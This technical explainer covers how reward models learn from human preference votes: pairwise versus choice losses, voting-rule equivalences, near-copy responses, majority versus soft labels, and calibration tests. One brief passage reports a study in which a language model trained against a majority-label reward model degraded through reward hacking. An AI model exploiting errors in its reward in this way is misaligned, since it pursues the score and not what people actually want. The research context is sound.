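Xu and colleagues tested the effect on a trained network using one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, instructed to prefer concise answers 30 percent of the time and informative answers the rest. In one training set, each query had one response from each model. In the other, each query had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The annotators picked a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time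 in both sets. A reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the preferred response in about 70 percent of test pairs after training on the two-response queries, but in fewer than half after training on the four-response queries.

The simple calculation predicts this reversal. If three similar GPT-4 responses divide 70 percent of the picks, each gets 23 percent, less than the 30 percent for GPT-3.5. A model that minimises the choice loss then gives a GPT-4 response a 44 percent chance of beating a GPT-3.5 response. The experiment shows that a neural network doesn't automatically avoid the problem by recognising similar texts. But Xu and colleagues built the candidate sets to contain near copies, used a single prompt and had no human annotators, so the result doesn't show how often the reversal occurs in practice.

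They also proved a more general result for a population with two groups, each of which likes only one kind of response. A language model generates the candidates, and a fraction z of them are the kind the majority likes. With three candidates per prompt, the choice loss gives the majority's kind the lower score whenever the majority is smaller than (1 + z)/3 of the population. If z is 80 percent, the majority has to exceed 60 percent of the population for its kind to score higher. With four candidates it has to exceed 66 percent, and the threshold approaches z as the sets grow. The choice loss penalises a kind of response for being common among the candidates, which could be awkward for a developer whose language model has already learned to produce what most people like.

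### Borda counts and plurality

The losses can also produce different rankings when no responses are near copies of each other. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 annotators ranked three responses in the order A, B, C, 35 ranked them B, C, A, and 25 ranked them C, B, A. The choice loss scores each response by the logarithm of its first-choice share, so it ranks A first, as plurality voting would, while all-pairs training ranks A last.

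| Response | First-choice share | Average pair share against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 67.5% |
| C | 25% | 42.5% |

The last column is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pairwise training ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from the candidates, freely adjustable scores, and a penalty on the squared scores, which guarantees that a finite best solution exists. It doesn't depend on why people disagree, so it covers lasting differences between groups as well as noise.

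At the optimum without a penalty, each response's average predicted chance of beating the others equals its true average pair share. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a short proof. The gradient's upward and downward pushes on each response cancel at the optimum, which happens when these two averages are equal. The argument also works when some responses appear as opponents more often than others, provided the averages weight opponents by how often they appear.

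All-pairs training therefore gets each response's average right, but it can get every individual pair wrong. In the example, the best fit looks like this:

| Pair | True pair share | All-pairs prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 68% |
| C over A | 60% | 52% |
| B over C | 75% | 67% |

Every prediction is off by about 8 points, yet the predictions for B still average 67.5 percent, those for C 42.5 percent and those for A 40 percent. Unlimited data won't remove these errors, because they come from fitting three pairwise shares to a single scale.

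Replacing individual votes with majority labels leads to a different ranking rule. As Halpern and colleagues' survey explains, pairwise training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example with two long answers, A1 beats B in every training label, so the gap between their scores grows without limit and the predicted probability that A1 is preferred approaches 100 percent. The responses are in the same order as with all the votes, but the labels no longer show that 40 percent of annotators disagree.

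### When one score per response is not enough

Pair shares fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores exactly only if their log odds sum to zero around any three responses. The log odds of a share are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share to its complement. The sum adds the log odds of the first response over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. In the Bradley-Terry model each term is a difference between two scores, so the scores cancel and the sum is zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact scores exist if and only if all such sums around cycles are zero.

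For A1, A2 and B, the sum is 0 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0, so all-pairs training can match all three shares, even though no individual in the example chooses between the long and short answers at random. For the 40, 35 and 25 annotators, going from B to C to A and back to B gives 1.10 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.10, so no scores can match all three shares. The condition concerns only the pattern of the votes, so a single score can represent a habit of favouring familiar formats or concise answers, even where that habit differs from what people would prefer on reflection.

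Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the error that results when this condition fails. In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preferences form a loop even though each annotator may have a consistent ranking. The log odds around the cycle sum to 2.08. Because the three responses are in symmetric positions, the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50 percent for each pair, which is off by 17 points every time.

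Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess log loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a model that knows the pair shares exactly, into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the model's internal representation is the same for different responses, so the model can't score them differently. Agreement cost arises when the shares preserved by that representation don't fit one scale. The excess loss is also at least twice the average squared gap between the predicted and true pair shares, so a low excess loss guarantees that this gap is small.

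A finer representation reduces the embedding loss but can expose more cycles, which raises the lower bound on the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff, and on three datasets, including the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, they found that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, the best achievable loss can't get worse if the finer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made, because freely chosen scores can always reproduce the coarser model's predictions. A rise at high levels of detail would have to come from something else, such as limited data or restrictions on the scores. A bigger network can learn to tell responses apart, but it can't make cyclic pair shares fit one scale.

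Cycles also explain when near copies disturb all-pairs training. If one set of scores matches all the pair shares, a new copy can take its original's score and the fit remains exact, so nothing else has to move. If the shares don't fit, the copy changes the compromise. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three groups of annotators whose majorities form a cycle. Response a beats b 64 percent of the time, b beats c 64 percent of the time, and c beats a 55 percent of the time. They add up each response's pair shares, counting 0.50 against itself:

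| Response | Borda total with a, b, c | Borda total after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy adds another opponent that b usually beats and a usually loses to, so b overtakes a even though the annotators' preferences and the pair shares haven't changed. Adding a response that isn't a copy can have a similar effect. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model trained by RLHF on two responses almost always produced the one the majority preferred, but adding a third response made it switch to the other of the original two.

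Procaccia and colleagues repair the pairwise loss by giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. They represent each response as a point in space and weight it by the volume of the region closer to it than to any other candidate. Most of a new copy's weight comes from the original response, so the rest of the fit hardly changes. They prove that the scores are stable when near copies are added, provided annotators' preferences change smoothly with distance.

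In a test with descriptions of Paris, GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses and simulated annotators who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near copies of responses changed the ordinary reward model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted model's average scores for each topic stayed about the same. The weighting depends on a definition of distance, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey. A developer has to decide when two answers count as close, and nearly identical texts can differ in a single crucial number.

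### Restricted scores

We have assumed so far that each response can have any score. In that case, all-pairs training respects unanimity, meaning that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. This follows from the Borda result, because the preferred response does at least as well against every other opponent and wins the direct comparison between the two.

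The guarantee can fail when reward models compute scores from shared parameters, as real ones do. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a proof of this for linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

Near copies are again part of the mechanism, which Hollender and Kraiczy illustrate with a single annotator, two almost identical responses and a third that is far from both. If the size of the weights is limited, the two similar responses always get similar scores, so the loss on that pair hardly depends on the weights. Training therefore sets the weights almost entirely to fit the two comparisons with the third response. The fitted model reverses the order of the two similar responses, which adds almost nothing to the loss.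 When several annotators disagree, very large score gaps greatly increase the loss, and this can limit the weights in the same way without an explicit rule.

These are existence proofs, so they don't measure how often a large language model would make such an error. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that linear rewards do respect unanimity in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, although the rewards may still contradict a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming, instead of fitting with a loss, to construct rewards that respect unanimity and agree with every majority whenever the majorities contain no cycle. These conditions constrain only the order of the responses. A model that ranks A1 above B satisfies them whether its prediction is 51 percent or 99 percent, so they can't replace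 a test of calibration.

### Pair shares or first-choice shares?

The case for pair shares is strongest when a developer wants to compare responses outside the set in which annotators saw them. If 60 percent of people prefer A1 to B, that share stays the same however many paraphrases of A1 a language model generates, but a first-choice share can change with the rest of the candidate set. During reinforcement learning, the language model keeps producing new responses that nobody has compared, so pair shares are the more natural target for a general-purpose reward model.

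However, the protection against near copies is a property of the true pair shares, and a fitted model has it only as far as its scores can match those shares. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the Borda rule, which ranks responses by their average pair shares, favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics argue it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

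First-choice shares are the right target when people will choose from the set, as when an image generator shows four pictures or a tool suggests several replies to a customer service agent. In the three-response example, a model trained with the choice loss predicts these shares correctly. Its predictions for A1 and A2 add up to 60 percent, the true share of people who want a long answer, while the all-pairs model predicts 75 percent. The choice-loss model is wrong only when someone uses its scores to compare A1 and B directly.

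Which loss to choose also depends on how strongly a developer optimises the language model. In the standard set-up, which penalises movement away from a reference model, the best language model gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score / penalty strength). Suppose the reference model produces A1, A2 and B equally often and the penalty strength is 1. With scores from the choice loss, the language model produces them 30, 30 and 40 percent of the time, which matches the population's 60–40 split between long and short answers. With scores from all pairs, long answers make up 75 percent. If the penalty is very weak, the language model almost always produces the highest-scoring response. Under the choice loss this is B, even though 60 percent of people prefer both A1 and A2 to it.

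Neither kind of share measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them and very valuable to the low-income minority, but pairwise training scores it below other content. The researchers prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to rank options by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

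Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations in which response b wins two thirds of the votes against response a. In the first, everyone favours b by the same modest amount, so each person picks it two thirds of the time. In the second, half the people favour b enormously and the other half mildly favour a. The average strength of preference for b can be arbitrarily large in the second population, but a reward model trained on the votes would learn the same reward gap between a and b from both.

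## What changes when each item has only a few votes?

Preference datasets usually have two to five votes per item. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) contains people's comparisons of actions by AI agents that handle private information, such as emails the agents wrote for a user. Its 1,150 training pairs have two to six annotators each, with a median of two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs of chatbot responses with three to five annotators each, following the procedure of the smaller HelpSteer2-Preference.

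| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PrivacyAlign | 2 to 6 in training, median 2 | two annotators agree 78% of the time |
| MultiPref | 4 | conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 | conflicting preferences on 24% of pairs; weighted kappa 0.88 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | weighted kappa 0.89 after filtering |

Annotators would agree 78 percent of the time if every pair split them seven to one. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two kappas look high partly because the teams first kept only the three votes on each pair that agreed most, then removed pairs on which even those three were far apart. Any five votes between two responses include at least three for the same one, so this filter would have made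 every pair with five votes unanimous if annotators had only chosen the better response. Because they used a six-point scale, some opposing votes remain after filtering, but Wang and colleagues leave a pair out of reward model training when its three votes average out to a tie.

### Three ways to use the same votes

Suppose two of three annotators prefer response A to response B. A developer can train on the majority label, which records a win for A and discards the dissenting vote. The developer can also enter each vote as a separate example, or enter the pair once with a soft label of 2/3. Halpern and colleagues note that preference datasets typically reduce the votes to a majority label.

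The loss on a soft label, like the choice loss with shares, is the average of the losses on the individual votes. Entering an item's m votes separately therefore gives m times the loss of entering its soft label once. The two methods have the same optimum if every item has the same number of votes or the developer weights each soft label by its vote count.

They can still differ during training. With shuffled single votes, the network processes the same pair several times in one pass, which is similar to the repetition that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. But Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, found little difference in an image classifier trained on labels from about 51 annotators per image. Its log loss on held-out human labels was 1.33 when they averaged the labels and 1.29 when they drew one annotator's label for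 each batch, a difference within the margin of error.

The weights matter more when the number of votes depends on how people voted. Tamber and colleagues sought extra votes on pairs where annotators disagreed without a clear majority. In a simple version, a third person votes only if the first two disagree. If 60 percent of people prefer A, the first two votes both go to A 36 percent of the time, both go to B 16 percent of the time, and split 48 percent of the time. The average soft label is then 61.6 percent, because collection stops early when the first two votes agree. Counting every vote equally gives exactly 60 percent. But it also gives a contested pair the weight of three votes and a unanimous pair the weight of two, which pulls the fit towards contested pairs if the model can't fit all the pairs.

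With a fixed number of votes per pair, the soft label equals the true share on average, but each label is a poor estimate of it. When the true share is 60 percent, three votes are unanimous on 28 percent of pairs, and the soft label for those pairs is 0 or 1. A model that gives similar predictions to similar pairs averages these errors out and learns 60 percent, while one that memorises the votes on each pair will be overconfident.

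### How majority labels inflate the scale

Majority labels cause a bias that averaging can't remove. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A, the majority of three favours A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8 percent. The majority of five favours A 68.3 percent of the time. A model trained on these labels learns those probabilities instead of 60 percent. The correct score gap is 0.41, but the model learns a gap of 0.61 from majorities of three, about 50 percent too large, and 0.77 from majorities of five, nearly 90 percent too large.

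| True pair share | Majority of three favours A | Gap multiplied by | Majority of five favours A | Gap multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 1.51 | 68.3% | 1.89 |
| 75% | 84.4% | 1.54 | 89.6% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 1.61 | 99.1% | 2.16 |

Collecting more votes per item makes the reward model's calibration worse if the developer reduces those votes to a majority label. With more votes, the label more reliably shows which response most people prefer, but it contains less information about the size of the minority.

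The multiplier is similar at every share, so dividing all the scores by one constant removes most of the inflation. With majorities of three, a divisor of 1.55 turns the three learned probabilities into 60, 75 and 91 percent. The developer needs some individual votes to find the divisor, but one per pair is enough, because a single random vote favours A with probability equal to the pair's share.

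With two votes per pair, the effect depends on how the developer handles ties. If a coin toss decides them, the label favours A with probability 0.36 + 0.24 = 60 percent, so there is no inflation. If the developer drops tied pairs, A wins 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69 percent of the remaining labels. This squares the odds and doubles the score gap, so dropping ties distorts the scale more than a majority of five does at this share. If a third annotator breaks the ties, the result is the same as a majority of three. Removing pairs with high disagreement, as the HelpSteer teams do, should inflate the scale similarly, by an amount that depends on the threshold.

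### When aggregation is more robust

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) analyses majority labels in a linear model. Each example has m independent votes, and all annotators share one set of weights on its features. A link function, such as the logistic curve, turns the weighted sum of the features into the probability of a vote. The pairwise loss with a linear reward fits this model if the features are differences between the two responses. The paper separates the direction of the weights, which determines which side the model favours, from their length, which determines its confidence.

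If the link function is correct, fitting all m votes per example recovers both the direction and the length of the weight vector as the number of examples grows, and the variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Fitting majority labels also recovers the direction, but the length is too large by a factor that grows like √m, and the variance of the direction shrinks only like 1/√m. This is because the majority almost always favours a side that is clearly ahead, so the label provides little information about the weights. Only examples near an even split remain informative, and their share falls as m grows. When most examples are close to even, aggregation loses little information.

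Cheng and colleagues also prove that a developer can't determine the right length from majority labels alone without knowing the number of votes and the link function. For any other length and any other number of annotators, some link function would produce the same majority labels. A developer therefore can't use a dataset of majority labels alone, however large, to calibrate a reward model to pair shares without further information or assumptions.

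The advantage can reverse if the link function is wrong, for example if real choices don't follow the logistic curve. The variance of the direction then stops falling towards zero as m grows if the developer fits all the votes, but keeps falling with majority labels. Majority labels can therefore give the better ranking when each example has many votes. They still inflate the scale of the rewards, so they don't help with calibration. The analysis also assumes that all annotators share the same weights, so it leaves out lasting differences in taste.

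It does offer some guidance on how to spend an annotation budget. If the link function is correct and the developer keeps all votes, a second vote on an old pair reduces the variance as much as a vote on a new one. If the link function is wrong, extra votes on old pairs eventually stop helping, but new pairs still do. For training alone, single votes on many pairs are therefore at least as good as several votes on fewer pairs, as long as they cost the same. (Repeated votes have other uses in testing.)

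### Majority and soft labels in trained models

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained ordinary pairwise reward models on majority labels and on soft labels. Majority labels produced larger score gaps, as the calculation predicts. With models based on Llama-3.2-3B, soft labels improved the Brier score on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, from 0.295 to 0.236 after training on MultiPref and from 0.285 to 0.267 after training on HelpSteer3. Accuracy was also slightly higher with soft labels. But always predicting 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, so even with soft labels, the model trained on HelpSteer3 did not give useful probabilities on this benchmark.

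The results on a second benchmark, RewardBench, were mixed. Soft labels gave a better Brier score after training on HelpSteer3 (0.169 against 0.178), but majority labels gave a better Brier score (0.194 against 0.209) and higher accuracy after training on MultiPref. Each RewardBench pair has one designated winner, so a model scores better when it is confident in that response, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model matches a divided population.

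A larger scale can also affect reinforcement learning, because multiplying the scores by 1.5 has the same effect as dividing the penalty for moving away from the reference model by 1.5. Fang and colleagues found that training a language model against the majority-label reward model quickly made its responses worse, as measured by a separate reward model. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in its reward model. The inflated scale may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

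A more controlled comparison comes from text classifiers rather than reward models. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 cyberbullying comments from Instagram. Five annotators rated the severity of each comment, and they were unanimous on only 4 percent. The researchers trained two versions of a classifier that differed only in their targets, then adjusted the probabilities of each. The Brier scores below compare predictions with the annotators' label shares:

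| Training target | Adjustment after training | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| majority label | none | 0.294 |
| majority label | temperature, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| majority label | 12-parameter map, fitted to label shares | 0.144 |
| label shares | none | 0.155 |
| label shares | 12-parameter map, fitted to label shares | 0.137 |

Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would score about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample. Correcting the finished model's overconfidence produced most of the improvement, and training on shares added a little more. The map worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to one vote per comment instead of five, which is consistent with the argument that single votes are enough to find the right scale. The pattern held only partly on two other datasets, about irony and abuse, where training on shares again added a small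 gain but the map did no better than temperature scaling.

Even with the adjustments, the uncertainty of Bisharat and colleagues' model separated contested comments from clear ones barely better than chance. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, had more success with ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels and 0.49 with majority labels. When Kohli trained on smaller samples of the votes, about ten per item gave most of the improvement in matching the label shares, but the ranking of items by disagreement kept improving until there were 20 to 50 votes per item. Kohli kept the number of training items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether single votes on more items would have worked as well.

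An average over all items can also hide the benefit of soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft labels helped image classifiers match the share of people who chose each label on images where people disagreed, but mostly made little difference where they agreed.

### First choices in a candidate set

Each response gets even fewer votes when annotators pick one favourite from a larger set. Suppose four responses have first-choice shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and three annotators vote. They pick three different responses 30 percent of the time, which leaves no winner, and all pick the same response only 10 percent of the time. On average, 1.8 of the four responses get no votes. The least popular one gets none 73 percent of the time.

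If the developer breaks three-way ties at random, the four responses receive the winning label 44, 30, 18 and 8 percent of the time. If the developer drops the ties, the figures become 50, 31, 15 and 4 percent, and the score gap between the most and least popular responses is 83 percent too large. Observed shares avoid this bias because they still average 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over many prompts.

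A response without votes has a target share of zero, so the choice loss pushes its score down however low it already is. Votes for similar responses to other prompts push its score back up, but only if the model generalises across prompts. A large network trained with repeated passes over a small dataset may instead memorise which responses happened to get no votes.

A common remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability to the other responses. A developer might add half a vote to each of the four responses, so that one without votes gets a target of 0.5/5, or 10 percent. This gives a much better estimate of the shares on one prompt, reducing the expected squared error, summed over the four responses, from 0.23 to 0.09. But it biases the training targets, which now average 34, 28, 22 and 16 percent. Smoothing may still help a model that would otherwise memorise the votes, but it will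 make a model that already averages over prompts underconfident.

Label smoothing, which softens every majority label by the same amount, can't replace information about which items divide people. Kohli tested five strengths of it, and none brought the correlation with human disagreement above 0.49. The strongest setting matched the label shares better than soft labels did on the most contested third of items, but much worse on the clearest third.

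Another option is to collect more information from each annotator. Three people who rank all four responses cast three votes on each of the six pairs. If each of them only picks a favourite, there is a 34 percent chance that nobody picks either of the two least popular responses, which leaves no evidence about the order of those two. Under the Plackett-Luce model, one full ranking of four equally good responses contains as much information as about 2.6 first choices. Ranking would be worthwhile if it takes less than about 2.6 times as long as picking a favourite, and annotators have to read all four responses in either case.

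When annotators' tastes differ, the better format depends on which shares the developer wants to estimate. Rankings work well for pair shares because they supply votes on every pair. But three rankings still contain only three first choices, and using the lower places to estimate first-choice shares brings back the errors of the full-ranking loss. Asking more people for a single pick is safer for first-choice shares.

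Annotators can also state probabilities. Collins and colleagues asked people for the one or two most likely labels of an image, with a probability for each, and to consider how 100 other workers might respond. With only one or two annotators per image, classifiers trained on these answers did better on nearly every measure than classifiers trained on ordinary labels. But each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with about 1.8 seconds for an ordinary label, so annotators could give roughly 18 ordinary labels in the same time. For preferences, one could similarly ask what fraction of people would choose A, but annotators may judge other people's tastes badly.

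### Few votes per item or few annotators overall

Few votes per item and few annotators overall are separate problems. If three new people vote on each of 10,000 pairs, each pair's vote share is noisy, but the errors are independent and average out across pairs. If the same three people vote on every pair, their shared habits affect the whole dataset, and the model learns them as if they were the population's preferences.

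Suppose that 60 percent of people consistently prefer short answers, and a developer recruits five annotators at random. The fraction of the five who prefer short answers has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and there is a 32 percent chance that most of them prefer long ones. Further votes from the same five people don't reduce this error. With 599 annotators, the number in PrivacyAlign, the standard error would be 2 points if each cast the same number of votes.

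Uneven workloads shrink the effective size of the pool. If 5 of 100 annotators cast half the votes and the other 95 share the rest equally, the pool is only as informative about lasting differences between annotators as 19 people with equal workloads. Uneven workloads wouldn't matter if disagreement were pure noise around a shared standard, because each vote would be an independent draw from the same distribution, whoever cast it.

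HelpSteer3 offers some evidence that annotator pools differ, even though more than 6,400 people contributed to it. Annotators from Scale AI labelled the general, science and coding prompts, and most often called one response "better". Annotators from Translated labelled the multilingual prompts, and more often called one response only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their annotators differently, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Comparing the two pools on the same prompts would distinguish these explanations.

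Overall averages can also hide differences between groups. In the irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used, men called 32 percent of the texts ironic and women 30 percent, but the majority of men and the majority of women disagreed on 26 percent of items. Some of these disagreements must come from small numbers of votes, but a model trained only on men's labels could still learn different answers from one trained only on women's. Training on the pooled label shares improved the match to both groups without narrowing the gap between them. Soft labels preserve how the annotators split but don't correct for who the annotators were.

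## Which held-out tests can tell the training losses apart?

Two reward models can predict different probabilities and still get the same test result, because each test depends on only some features of the scores. Pair accuracy, the most common test, doesn't depend on the size of the score gaps. Neither does best-of-K accuracy, which measures how often the highest-scoring of K responses is an annotator's favourite. We can find out which features affect a test by changing the scores in a known way and checking whether the result can change.

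| Test | Affected by scale | Affected by prompt offsets | Compares the scores with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | no | no | the winner of each pair |
| Best-of-K accuracy | no | no | the favourite in each set |
| Pair log loss or Brier score | yes | no | pair shares |
| First-choice log loss or Brier score | yes | no | first-choice shares |
| Full-ranking log loss | yes | no | shares of complete rankings |
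| Selection across prompts | no | yes | ratings of the selected responses |

In the last test, a developer pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring fraction and averages their ratings. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change which responses are kept, but raising the scores of all the responses to one prompt can cause more of them to be kept.

Accuracy can still separate two losses if they rank the responses differently. In the example with two long answers, A1 and A2, and a short answer B, 60 percent of annotators prefer the long answers. The choice loss ranks B first, so its accuracy on A1 against B is 40 percent, while all-pairs training gets 60 percent. If 80 percent of annotators prefer the long answers, both losses rank A1 above B and get 80 percent accuracy. But the choice-loss model gives A1 only a 67 percent chance of beating B, an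 error that accuracy can't detect. With two long answers, the losses rank the responses differently only if between 50 and 67 percent of annotators prefer the long ones.

The pair log loss and Brier score do detect this error. However, votes on pairs contain no information about how people choose from larger sets. Suppose everyone in a second population shared one noisy standard, with scores of 0.41 for A1 and A2 and 0 for B. The pair shares would be the same as in the original 60–40 population, but B would get 25 percent of first choices instead of 40. All-pairs training would produce the same reward model for both populations. That model would predict pairs perfectly in both, but first choices correctly only in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues, that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings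 of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences.

### Calibration for pairs, first choices and rankings

Thies and colleagues formally define several senses in which a model that predicts rankings can be calibrated. A model has full-rank calibration if, among all prompts for which it predicts the same probabilities over complete rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. Sub-k calibration requires the same for the relative order of any k responses, regardless of where the others rank, so sub-2 calibration is calibration on pairs. Top-k calibration requires it for the responses in the first k places and their order, so top-1 calibration is calibration on first choices.

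Full-rank calibration implies calibration on pairs and on first choices, because pair and first-choice probabilities are sums of ranking probabilities. But neither of these two implies the other. In one of Thies and colleagues' counterexamples, annotators produce all six rankings of A, B and C equally often. A model gives probability 1/3 to each of the rankings ABC and CBA, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Three rankings place A above B, and their probabilities are 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to the correct 1/2. The other two pairs also come out at 1/2. But the model's first-choice probabilities are 5/12 for A, 1/6 for B and 5/12 for C, when each should be 1/3.

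A model can also get the first-choice probabilities right and a pairwise probability wrong. For example, a model might give probability 1/3 to each of the rankings A > B > C, B > A > C, and C > A > B. Every response then has the correct first-choice probability of 1/3, but A has a 2/3 chance of beating B instead of the correct 1/2.

A reward model with one score per response could not make either set of predictions. If it gives every pair even odds, the scores must be equal, so its first-choice probabilities are 1/3 each. The counterexamples still work for such a model if the annotators and the reward model swap roles. If the annotators produce the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A a third of the time each and the other four rankings a twelfth of the time each, a reward model that scores all three responses equally is right about every pair but wrong about first choices.

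Thies and colleagues' general proof also changes the annotators instead of the model. It starts with a calibrated model and shifts annotators towards one ranking and its exact reverse. The two rankings put every pair of responses in opposite orders, so the shift cancels out in the pair shares. It doesn't cancel out in the first-choice shares, because only the top response in each ranking gains first choices. The proof matters for reward models because the predictions can come from a Plackett-Luce model, as long as the annotators don't follow one.

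(The theorems compare sub-k with top-k calibration for the same k, so the comparison between pairs and first choices rests on the small examples. There is also an exception: if a model is top-k calibrated for all places but the last, it is full-rank calibrated, because those places determine the whole ranking.)

Full-rank calibration implies the other kinds, but testing it soon becomes impractical because even ten responses have 3.6 million possible rankings. In one dataset that Thies and colleagues used, 602 rankings of 15 films include only 260 of the 1.3 trillion possible orders. Expected calibration error on that dataset was close to zero almost regardless of a model's quality, because the predicted probabilities were close to zero. Pairs and first choices have larger probabilities, and they are the predictions that developers use.

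### The crossed test

A test of the losses should therefore score every model on both pair shares and first-choice shares. Under the Brier score, a model's excess is how much worse it scores than a model that knows the true shares. For a pair, the excess is the share error, which is the squared gap between the predicted and true shares. For first choices, it is the sum of the squared gaps over all the responses. In the 60–40 example, all-pairs training predicts first-choice shares of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 percent when the true shares are 30, 30 and 40, so its first-choice excess is 0.075² + 0.075² + 0.15² = 0.034. Training with the choice loss predicts that A1 beats B 43 percent of the time when the true share is 60 percent, so its excess on that pair is 0.029.

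| Training | Excess on A1 against B | Excess on first choices |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 0 | 0.034 |
| choice loss | 0.029 | 0 |
| full-ranking loss | 0.004 | 0.060 |

The numbers can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the last column is the sum of three gaps. All-pairs training and the choice loss are each perfect in one column and wrong in the other. A developer who tested only one kind of share would therefore rate whichever loss resembles that test as better.

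The reward models being compared should start from the same language model and train on the same rankings, with only the loss changed. The comparison could also include a model trained on pairs that match each annotator's winner with each loser. In theory, this model ends up with the same scores as the choice-loss model, so if it does better on pairs, its loss is probably easier to train with.

If one loss does better in both columns, its model has probably learned more about the responses, since the conflict between the two kinds of share would make a different loss do better in each. If neither column shows a difference, the annotators may follow the Plackett-Luce model closely on the tested prompts, in which case the choice of loss matters little for these shares.

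Both columns require several annotators per candidate set. Complete rankings are convenient because one ranking of four responses supplies six pair votes and one first choice. Larger collections mostly contain votes on pairs, which can fill only the first column. Fang and colleagues, for example, prepared soft labels for about 77,000 comparisons from four public datasets. The test also needs many votes, because even a model that predicts the true shares exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.24 on A1 against B and 0.66 on first choices, many times larger than the differences in the table.

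Developers can save votes by collecting them on the response pairs where the models disagree most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models this way in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For each of the 45 pairings of models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the two models' score gaps differed most, drawing from 1,000 prompts with five responses each. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the 450 pairs. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard reward model benchmark.

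A crossed test would need changes to this method. Luo and colleagues divide each model's scores by their range over the whole dataset, which removes the scale and makes the gaps depend on prompt offsets. Using differences between predicted probabilities instead would avoid both problems. A single verdict from a language model also doesn't show how people would split, so each selected item would need several human votes. The selected items are unusual by design, so average errors on them don't estimate average errors on ordinary prompts.

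### Refitting the temperature

Some differences in the crossed test may come from reward scale alone. To check, a developer can apply temperature scaling to each model, fitting the temperature on votes from separate prompts, and repeat the test.

In the 60–40 example, dividing the full-ranking model's scores by 1.71 changes its prediction for A1 over B from 67 percent to the correct 60 percent. The model then makes the same predictions as the all-pairs model, so its error on pairs was only one of scale. The choice-loss model can't be repaired this way because it ranks B above A1, and no positive temperature reverses an order. Its best correction is a temperature so high that every prediction approaches 50 percent, which reduces its excess on pairs from 0.029 to 0.010. The all-pairs model can reduce its excess on first choices from 0.034 to 0.007, but only by giving all three responses nearly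 equal probabilities.

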